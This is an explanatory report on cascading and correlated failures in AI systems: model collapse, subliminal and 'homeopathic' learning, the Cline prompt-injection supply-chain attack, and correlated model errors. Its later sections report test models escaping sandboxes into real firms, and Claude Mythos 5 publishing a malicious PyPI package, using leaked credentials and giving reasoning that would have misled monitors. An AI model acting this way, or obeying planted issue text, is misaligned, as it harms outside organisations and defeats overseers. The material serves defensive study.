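- In Replace One, a new article replaced one original page in each round, for up to 20 rounds.
- In Search, each new article joined a pool with the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten best-matching passages, for up to 30 rounds.

A question counted as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same things, such as the same restaurants. For questions without such lists, a judge model had to find that the answers were paraphrases of one another. By the last round, 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6%) had collapsed. About 8% had met the definition before the model had read any of its own articles. The Search simulation, the most realistic of the three, collapsed in 75% of 1,002 runs, and the other two collapsed in 88% of their combined 526 runs. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all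 showed the effect. In a control without self-written articles, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling.

Replacing one article was often enough to cause collapse. In the Replace One runs with GPT-5.2 Chat, about 3% of the comparison questions had collapsed at the start and 22.8% had after the first replacement. Replacing every source at once raised the figure only slightly more, to 28.7%. Which answer survived depended partly on chance, since nine runs of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch ended with different lists. Even items that all ten initial answers had named disappeared by the end 7% to 10% of the time.

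To find out why a single article had so much influence, Druck and Smith looked at which sources the model cited after the first replacement. It cited its own articles at a rate of 38.9%, other AI-written pages at 9.4% and human-written pages at 7.4%. To check whether its own articles were simply better, they had GPT-5.2 score every source on eight qualities. Among sources with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model still cited its own articles at a rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for the original pages. In a statistical model that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points, while AI authorship in general made no difference.

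This looks like self-preference, but Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model favoured the articles' style or their content. They also did not test whether a model over-cites another model's articles. Unlike most of the original pages, the model's own articles were written to answer the exact question from the same sources. An article by another model or a careful person might have had the same advantage. If so, the loop could start from far more pages, because it would not depend on a model finding its own work.

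The simulations also make the new article easier for a search tool to find than it probably would be on the real web, where people phrase questions in different ways and other writers keep publishing. In Replace All and Replace One, the model always receives the new article. In Search, the article has to compete, but nobody else publishes anything during the 30 rounds, and each article addresses the exact question that will be asked again. Druck and Smith do not claim to have proved that such a collapse is already happening, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards against it.

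### Lost variety and lost accuracy

A collapsed answer isn't necessarily wrong. There is no correct list of the best streamers, so ten identical lists are less varied than ten different ones but no less true. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because agreement is desirable when a question has a single right answer. Yu and colleagues did use questions with known answers, and found that the sources changed while accuracy held steady.

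Dolezal and colleagues found a similar split on the web at large when they compared 33 monthly samples of new websites from August 2022 to May 2025. Pages were more alike in meaning in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47), but the rate of factual errors was not significantly correlated with the amount of AI text (−0.19). Most American adults in their survey believed that pages were becoming more alike and that factual errors were increasing. However, AI text increased throughout the period, so anything else that changed over those years could have made the pages more alike. The 33 samples are also too few to rule out a small rise in errors.

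Even so, lost variety can make later errors harder to correct. If eight of ten search results were made by merging the same few pages, their agreement adds no evidence, as with the two documents in the April check of the valve summary. So steady accuracy today doesn't show that people will catch the next mistake.

### Model collapse

In the training loop, repeated copying can remove information even if every generated statement is true. Suppose a model learns from 100 statements about the brass valve, two of which mention that the version with a red handle will stay on sale. It generates 100 new statements at random, each with a 2% chance of mentioning the red handle, and the next model learns only from these. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If that happens, no later model can recover the fact. Otherwise, the new set may contain one such statement, or three, and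 the next model learns from that proportion.

Random choice favours neither kind of statement, so the red handle's average share over many such chains of models stays at 2%. But each chain eventually ends up with only one kind of statement. The red handle disappears in 98% of chains and is the only version left in the other 2%.

Variety disappears faster when the set of statements is smaller. One measure of variety is the chance that two statements picked at random differ. With *n* statements, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*n* in each generation, so it halves after about 69 generations with 100 statements and after fewer than seven with ten. The answers in Druck and Smith's simulations depended on about ten sources at a time, which may be one reason they became uniform so quickly.

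Model collapse, a term from 2023, is the gradual loss of quality or variety in models that train on other models' output. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues showed it in language models trained repeatedly on their own output. According to Druck and Smith, the models' text became less varied and eventually stopped resembling the original data. Besides random sampling, Druck and Smith mention imperfect learning as a cause, because a model never fits its training data exactly.

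### Does keeping the original data prevent it?

In the valve example, each generation is trained without any of the data used for earlier ones, but developers don't need to discard that data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models avoided collapse when each generation trained on the original data and all the synthetic data produced since. Other researchers had concluded that keeping real data only slows the decline.

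Keeping the data from earlier generations limits how far the error can grow. If the expected squared error from the original sample is 1, training each model only on the last model's output adds another 1 per generation, giving 2 after one generation and 11 after ten. If the data instead accumulate in equal batches, the first synthetic batch is half of the total, so its random error counts for half as much and adds only 1/4 to the expected squared error. The next batch is a third of the total and adds 1/9. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit.

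*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that it is worse in larger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. *Position* (2025), a paper about what "model collapse" means, argues that real data need not keep a fixed share of the total, because when data accumulate, the error stays bounded even as the real share falls towards zero.

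The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Strong Model Collapse* asks whether a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data does worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. Its critics ask whether the error grows without limit. An error that levels off at 1.64 is worse than an error of 1 but does not grow without limit, so each side could cite it as support. The calculation also assumes that the errors in the synthetic data are purely random. *Strong Model Collapse* deals with synthetic data that differ systematically from real data, and more data cannot average that difference away. If a tenth of the training text wrongly lists a valve as discontinued, the error will still be in a tenth of the text after ten times as much is collected with the same mix.

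Later work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved mathematically, but that some models collapse severely even when data accumulate. It assumes that nobody corrects the synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data, and as possible with even a small synthetic share. Researchers broadly agree about training only on synthetic data. Whether a smaller share causes collapse depends on how the synthetic text differs from the real text and on whether anything corrects it.

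Actual training is much messier than either model of it. People keep writing, and developers choose what to train on. AI models have kept improving as AI text has spread, which counts against the bleakest forecasts. Dolezal and colleagues note that most work after a model's initial training uses newly made data or practice environments, and they expect little effect at that stage. They also consider it an open question whether models degrade when trained on text from many different models instead of their own predecessors.

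Keeping the original data is also easier for old facts than for new ones. A web archive from before 2022 contains almost no AI text, but it also lacks later information, such as a notice a supplier sent in 2026. For recent events, a developer has to separate human reports from AI ones with the detectors described above, or find sources with a reliable provenance record.

### Traits that pass through training data

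Training data can carry a model's habits and preferences as well as its mistakes. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and then had it continue number sequences. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to favour the same animal. They called this subliminal learning. A filter for false or suspicious statements would find none, because the data contain only numbers.

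Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, so a company that trains on a rival's output should be less exposed to it. The condition is easier to meet when a developer uses one version of a model to help build the next. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI has not disclosed how its training service works, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether those results depend on LoRA.

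Training data that looks acceptable can also pass on harmful traits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers told the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded.

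Screening can fail because data that are harmless on their own can change a model's behavior when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the original lists did not have this effect, and even 20 times as many such lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

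Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the result, which they test with a simple statistical model. In the original lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the training data doesn't show which of them goes with the German-speaking teacher. The student tends to link the trait to the task, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The added lists have the same task with other names and no trace of German, so only the name can account for the difference.

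The pattern also appeared without subliminal learning, when the researchers trained models on obsolete bird names from a nineteenth-century book and the models adopted the manner of that century. In an image classifier for which they trained all the weights without LoRA, adding correctly labelled pictures raised the rate of a planted error from 9.8% to 60.5% on images that carried the trigger. Clean data increased misalignment less. In one model, it raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under a particular instruction and did not change the rate under a normal one. The language models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one learned to answer in German without any clean data when the training set was large enough. The experiments show that the effect is possible, but not how often it would arise by accident in a large developer's data.

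If it does arise, it undermines a common way of checking data. An auditor might train a test model on a new dataset, find nothing wrong and approve the dataset. Another team could then rely on that approval and combine the dataset with clean data of the same kind. But the mixture can teach a model something that the dataset alone did not. To find the problem, the second team would have to train a model on the mixture and test it with questions that contain the trigger.

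## How do failures cross from one organisation to another?

Suppose the manufacturer's help agent copies "brass valve discontinued" into a maintenance guide that the manufacturer publishes for its customers. A customer's purchasing agent retrieves the guide and orders a different valve, even though the brass one is still on sale. The manufacturer can correct its own knowledge base, but it can't correct the customer's records, and it may not know who has read the guide.

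Software travels between organisations much as published data does. Programmers build on packages of code that other people maintain, which they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Many computers fetch the latest version automatically, so a bad update can reach thousands of them before anybody reads it. Organisations also share build systems, which turn source code into finished releases, and the components that run inside those systems. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* describes a flaw in one such component, which runs Anthropic's model Claude. An attacker could have used the flaw to reach every project that relied on the component.

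Failures can also cross through credentials. A program often uses a token, a secret code that works like a password, to prove that it has the right to publish a package or read a database. A package registry can check that a token is valid but not who is holding it, so anyone who steals one can act with its owner's authority.

Companies that use the same model provider can also suffer a common-cause failure, even if they never exchange data.

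### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised update to its command-line program, after the developers or their software had repeatedly trusted things without checking them enough.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post on GitHub, which hosts its code. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent, which used Claude and could run commands on the build system. The developers were relying on the model to sort strangers' text without following any instructions in it.

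The agent could not change the source code, but it shared a cache with more important jobs. Build jobs keep files in a cache to avoid downloading them again. One job that used Cline's cache published a test version of the software every night and held the tokens needed to publish it. That job reused cached files without checking which job had put them there.

The test version was also less separate from the real one than it looked. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that the registries tied each token to a publisher or a package. A token for publishing the test version could therefore also publish the version that ordinary users install.

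Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without an answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The developers checked their work on an npm management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, but the developers trusted their earlier check and replied on 11 February that they had revoked all the earlier tokens.

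At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline. The Cline program itself was unchanged, but installing this version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads in that time.

Ordinary traffic would produce about that many downloads. A report by the security company Socket, listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, says the program usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week, which is about 4,300 in eight hours. The attacker did not have to persuade anyone, because people and automated builds were already downloading the latest version.

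The Next Web reports that OpenClaw ended up on roughly 4,000 developers' systems, but the number of people affected was probably lower, because a single build system can download a package many times and security scanners download packages too. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Sources also disagree about how dangerous the update was. Likhith of the security company StepSecurity describes OpenClaw as a valuable foothold for an attacker because it has broad access to the computer and runs a service in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the impact was low because the update neither installed nor started that service. Plate's point is more relevant to this release, but the same method could have delivered something harmful.

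StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the update 14 minutes after it appeared. A user account had published it by hand, and it lacked the provenance record that Likhith says earlier versions carried. npm distributed it anyway because the old type of token still worked.

### Confirmed and presumed links

There is good evidence for the beginning and end of the incident, from the malicious issue to the update, but not for the middle. News reports tend to present it all as a single chain. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered an important piece of the evidence, a deleted issue, from a public archive.

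| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on GitHub could try to make the agent run commands | Cline acknowledged the flaw, and Khan reproduced it in a copy of the project | Confirmed |
| Somebody tried this on the real project | Bargury recovered the issue, posted on 28 January | Confirmed |
| The agent complied, and altered files reached the nightly job | Nightly jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February | Presumed |
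| The npm token leaked from the nightly job | The token leaked, but nobody has published proof of how | Presumed |
| Somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline traced the release to it | Confirmed |
| The person who posted the issue also published the update | Bargury attributes both to one GitHub account | Presumed |

Khan thinks someone tampered with the cache but says it is unclear whether they got in through the agent, which was "the most obvious path". SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done with the agent and the cache but does not say that anyone did it.

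Bargury is highly confident that one account carried out the whole attack. But *Claude Code transcript* (2026), the working notes from the day before, lists as an open question whether a third person had obtained the stolen token and published the update. The report gives no direct evidence to settle this.

Bargury also suggests that the attacker learned of the flaw from Khan's tests. Khan had run them on a copy of Cline's project that was public at the time, and the issue of 28 January used nearly the same wording. If so, the attacker took the method from these tests while Cline had still not answered Khan's private report.

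### What the AI agent added

In the presumed chain, only the agent's decision to act on the text of an issue depended on a model's judgment. The shared cache, the shared publishing identity, the surviving token and the automatic installation of updates were all ordinary security weaknesses. The update installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, but it could have installed any other program.

Even the first link can occur in conventional software. Bargury found that the same account had attacked a test project belonging to the software company New Relic shortly before posting the issue. That project used an ordinary script, not an AI model, and the script could run outside text as a command. A programmer can fix such a script, but an agent may follow planted instructions in some cases and not in others. Claude followed the planted instruction in all of Khan's tests, but it refused when an automated attacker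 tried a similar trick on a different Claude-based reviewer later in February, The Next Web reports.

The agent is probably also why the dangerous connection existed. A conventional program can't do much with a bug report written in ordinary prose, so without the agent the developers would have had little reason to connect bug reports to a command line. Cline now describes the arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

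### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems. The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests.

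On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 9 September, Anthropic's follow-up assessment (2026) added a fourth incident that the first review had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

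In each incident, a model was looking for a secret that the testers had hidden in a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Neither company had adequately checked that the environment was sealed, and the mistaken assumption went into the model's instructions as fact.

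Most of the incidents were direct break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. These failures crossed between organisations, but they were not cascades in the sense used here, because the victims had not accepted an AI system's output as a trusted input.

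The four incidents also had a common cause. The models passed nothing to one another, but all were in tests from the same supplier with the same kind of misconfiguration. Closing the connection would have prevented all four, but not a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

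### Who installed the package

The incident closest to a cascade also involved Claude Mythos 5, which found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model registered a PyPI account and published a malicious package under that name, expecting the company to install it. The package was on the real PyPI for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it.

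Fifteen outside systems installed the package in that time. In September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware, so nobody is known to have installed it for ordinary use. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials while running the package, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

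The chain from the package to the scanner to the database depended on an ordinary mistake. The scanner ran suspicious code, so it should not have held credentials that worked elsewhere. Download counts are also a poor measure of harm here, because most of the 15 downloaders were probably doing their job without any damage, while one gave the model access to a database.

The model's judgment mattered much more here than in the Cline incident, because no person chose to attack PyPI. The model devised the plan, tried many email providers and looked for money to pay for a phone number before it found a way to register. Early on, it noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

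In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe what they had been told. It revised this view in September. Anthropic showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 run one at a time to fresh copies of the model, and the copies classed 79% as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Adding hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge the possibility but did not significantly change what it did. Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those trials it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

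The model's reasoning could also have misled a safeguard. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's false claim that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards that Anthropic tested would have caught the incident.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because they all make the same mistakes. If ten companies use one model to screen job applicants, an applicant whom the model misjudges may be rejected by all ten.

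Using models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models in one collection and 349 in another. When two models in the first collection both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more often, after adjustment for other characteristics. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

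Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the expected share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. This comparison exaggerates the harm from shared mistakes, because 20 firms that judged applicants perfectly would also reject the same unsuitable ones.

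*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. These correlations have a similar problem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even without any common training. The correlations need to be compared with those between independent forecasters before they can show how much the models have in common.

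### When hard questions look like shared flaws

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. If all the questions are equally hard and the models err independently, both will be wrong on about four. Now suppose 80 questions are easy, so each model gets 95% of them right, and 20 are hard, so each gets only 20% right. Each model still averages 80 correct answers, but both will now be wrong on about 13 questions, even though neither influences the other and they share no particular flaw.

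*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two collections that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models are independent. The researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if nearly all the models make the same mistake on it. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, but they did find it once they added models from other companies. They conclude that the available data can't determine which explanation is right.

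When a company uses one model to check another, how often both fail together often matters more than why. In the example above, the second model also fails on 13 of the 20 questions the first model got wrong, so it is a poor checker whatever the cause. The cause matters when the company chooses a fix. If similar models share a flaw, a less similar model may help, but if the questions are hard for every model, the company needs outside evidence, such as the supplier's price list.

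### Combining different models

Correlated mistakes also occur in software written by people. Engineers have long tried to reduce joint failures by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This method assumes that the versions fail independently, but an experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that versions written by separate human teams often fail on the same inputs.

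In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested the same idea with twelve models and 224 programming problems. On average, a single program had an 88% chance of passing every test, and a majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to about 95%, so the vote achieved 44% of the possible gain. When all the programs came from one model, it achieved less than 30%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model. The calculation of the possible gain treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the shortfall probably reflects difficult tests rather than flaws the programs shared.

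Results vary with the task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites another experiment in which voting among three versions cut the average number of failures by two thirds, from about 387 to 131. Voting in Nogueira and colleagues' study cut the share of failing programs by only a quarter, though the two experiments counted failures differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also points out that a group of models can't correct a faulty specification that they all follow, and that a measurement of their independence may no longer hold after one of them changes.

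A company's name is a poor guide to how different its model is from others, so Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together instead of separately. Answers that share more patterns compress better together. After removing the effects of length and of how often each character appeared, they found that pairs whose patterns differed more gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once they had accounted for differences in pattern.

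The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. When deciding by majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way made about a tenth fewer wrong decisions than other groups of similar ability. That is useful for a method that needs only the models' ordinary output, but most of the errors remain. Tieman and Markou tested models on questions with fixed answers and left tool-using agents for later work.

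### Hidden dependencies in critical infrastructure

An organisation can only allow for flaws its suppliers share if it knows which components they use. Suppose a power company buys demand forecasts from two vendors so that one can cover for the other, and each forecast is badly wrong 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both forecasts will be wrong at once for less than one hour a year. But if both vendors use the same model, which the contracts would not show, and it causes half of each vendor's failures, both will be wrong at once for about 44 hours a year.

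*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water, transport and health care. It describes how operators depend on models, document collections, software libraries, cloud services and update channels, many of which they can't inspect because a vendor controls them. Staff add more dependencies when they use public chatbots for troubleshooting or coding without approval, a practice known as shadow AI. Inventories of the AI components in a product could reveal some of these dependencies, but the tools for making them are immature, according to the review.

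Even a complete list of suppliers might not reveal that two models are closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. This suggests a common origin but doesn't prove one. A buyer who chose these two models for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

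Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical cascade in a power grid. An attacker alters a document that a vendor's AI assistant uses, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator short of time accepts it because it resembles normal procedure. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and delay the recovery. The altered document and the strain on the grid could occur without AI, but the assistant adds a persuasive recommendation and can give the same one to every operator who uses the product.

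The scenario combines a cascade with a common-cause failure. Isolating the first grid could protect its neighbour from overloaded lines, but not from receiving the same bad advice. Thapa and colleagues discuss both kinds of failure under the heading of propagation.

There is little direct evidence of how often failures cross from one organisation to another. In the review by Thapa and colleagues, only 23 sources dealt with the spread of failures between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They say the evidence on spread is sparse because AI-related cascades between sectors are hard to observe. They also caution that the number of sources on a subject doesn't measure how many incidents have occurred.

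## How can a system be checked for cascading risk before it fails?

A check for cascading risk has to cover the connections between components as well as the components themselves. Tests of the mail assistant alone could have shown that it sometimes drops qualifications, but not that doing so could lead to an order for 2,000 valves. Analysts can use several methods, some written for AI agents and others borrowed from older fields such as nuclear safety. All of them work better with a map of how information moves through the system.

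### Mapping the valve system

The analyst starts by drawing every route information takes. The supplier's notice goes to the mail assistant, whose summary goes into the knowledge base. The help agent uses the summary to answer the production planner and the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent writes an order, which joins the documents the help agent can search. If the company copies the help agent's answers into its maintenance guide, the claim also reaches customers.

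Next, the analyst marks each place where somebody or something accepts AI-made content, and notes what the receiver could compare it with:

| Handover | What the receiver could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Summary to knowledge base | The supplier's notice |
| Knowledge base to help agent | The notice, if the agent can open the mailbox |
| Help agent's answer to purchasing agent | The supplier's price list |
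| Purchase order to company search | Nothing in the order itself, which names no source |
| Maintenance guide to customers | The supplier's website |

Only the mail assistant reads the notice, so no other component will detect a bad summary unless it goes back to the mailbox. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends looking for such single points of failure and testing most thoroughly the abilities that have no backup.

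To find loops, the analyst follows the arrows out of each data store until they end or lead back to it. Here, one route runs from the company's documents to the help agent, then to the purchasing agent, then to a purchase order, and back to the documents.

The analyst then names the losses the company wants to avoid. They include money spent on unneeded valves, a halt in production if the steel valves don't fit, and customers who stop buying a product that is still on sale.

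It also matters who can change each part of the map. The framework by Reid and colleagues, the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can misjudge which of these it is in. A service built for human customers becomes a multi-agent system as soon as a customer sends an agent to use it. The manufacturer might regard its knowledge base as internal, although a supplier's agent may have written the notice and a customer's agent may read the guide.

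### Threat lists

A threat list describes ways that systems of a certain kind can fail, and a team checks whether each could happen in its own system. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present OWASP's list as a shared language for security work. Using its entry on cascading failures, ASI08, the manufacturer's team would ask whether a false signal could pass between its agents. It plainly could, but the entry's short definition doesn't help the team find the handover that matters or estimate how often it will go wrong.

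The entries also overlap. In slides by Sotiropoulos, the explanations of how cascading failures and memory poisoning arise are almost identical, probably because of a copying error. The example for the entry on people's excessive trust in agents also resembles the valve case. An assistant tells a finance employee that a payment to a supplier is safe because "policy requirements were verified". The verification relied on a poisoned memory, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. This event involves a bad memory, a cascade and misplaced trust, so a company that assigns each entry to a different team may have nobody looking at the whole chain.

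Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) draws on more practical experience. The company's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, based its first list in April 2025 largely on interviews and reasoning about possible threats. The update adds seven failure modes after 12 months of attacks on deployed agent systems. The closest to a cascade is "session context contamination", in which material from early in a long session biases the agent's later reasoning, although no single step looks abnormal.

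All seven entries concern attackers or information that would help them, so a team that used only these could easily overlook an accidental error like the mail assistant's. The weakness that the red team exploited most consistently, human approval, matters for accidents too. People grew tired of requests, or approved a series of small steps whose combined effect deserved a review. A step marked "employee approves the order" on the map therefore may not stop a bad order.

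### Fault trees and overlapping checks

A fault tree traces one loss back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for a missile system. The nuclear industry later made it a central part of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do.

Suppose an employee must now approve large orders. The manufacturer will then buy valves it doesn't need only if four things happen. Using invented probabilities, suppose the mail assistant drops an important qualification from 2% of notices, the help agent answers without opening the notice 90% of the time, the purchasing agent orders without asking the supplier 80% of the time, and the employee approves the order 70% of the time. The chance of all four happening is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 1%. If the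 company receives 500 such notices a year, it would place about five unneeded orders.

An analyst must estimate each of these probabilities on the assumption that the earlier events have already happened. The employee might reject 95% of ordinary mistaken orders but only 30% of those that give "brass valve discontinued" as the reason. With the 95% figure, the analyst would estimate less than one unneeded order a year.

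The same problem arises when a company relies on several checks. Suppose two AI systems check every summary, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. The chance that both miss an error is 10% multiplied by the chance that the second system misses an error that the first has missed:

| How the second check performs on errors the first has missed | Both miss | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
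| Misses 10%, as it does overall (independent checks) | 1% | 10 |
| Misses 50% | 5% | 50 |
| Misses all of them | 10% | 100 |

In the last row, the second check adds nothing. With a third check that also misses 10% of errors, an average of one error in 1,000 would get through if all three checks were independent, but 100 in 1,000 would get through if they all missed the same errors. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a company shouldn't assume its checks are independent without measuring it.

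A tester can check for cascading risk by giving two systems the same planted errors and counting those that both miss. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* outlines a similar test for five hypothetical fraud detectors built on one model. The tester gives all five the same transactions, including new kinds of fraud, and looks for cases where they confidently agree on the wrong answer. The paper also suggests measuring how similar the agents' answers are, but warns that agents can seem more varied than they are because they word the same idea differently. Counting shared misses avoids that problem.

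Fault trees are harder to use for AI agents than for pumps. Engineers have long failure records for many types of pump, but a new prompt or model version can suddenly change an agent's error rate. A standard fault tree also can't contain a loop, so the analyst has to cut the route from the purchase order back to the company's documents, or redraw it as a series of dated steps. Even when the probability estimates are poor, the tree shows which events must coincide to cause a failure.

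### Losses without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which every part works as designed. The analyst lists the losses, then draws who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. The analyst then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For the purchasing agent's power to order replacement valves, they are:

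- The agent doesn't order replacements when the supplier really is discontinuing the valve.
- It orders them when the valve will stay on sale.
- It orders them too early, before anyone has confirmed the notice.
- It keeps a repeat order running after the company has corrected its records.

The analyst then looks for reasons each could happen. The purchasing agent could order unnecessary replacements because it has incorrect information about what the supplier sells and receives no feedback that would correct it. This could happen without any component misreading the notice. Suppose the company had limited summaries to eight words, and the mail assistant had left out the handle colour to stay within the limit. Every component would have followed its instructions, and the company would still have bought the steel valves.

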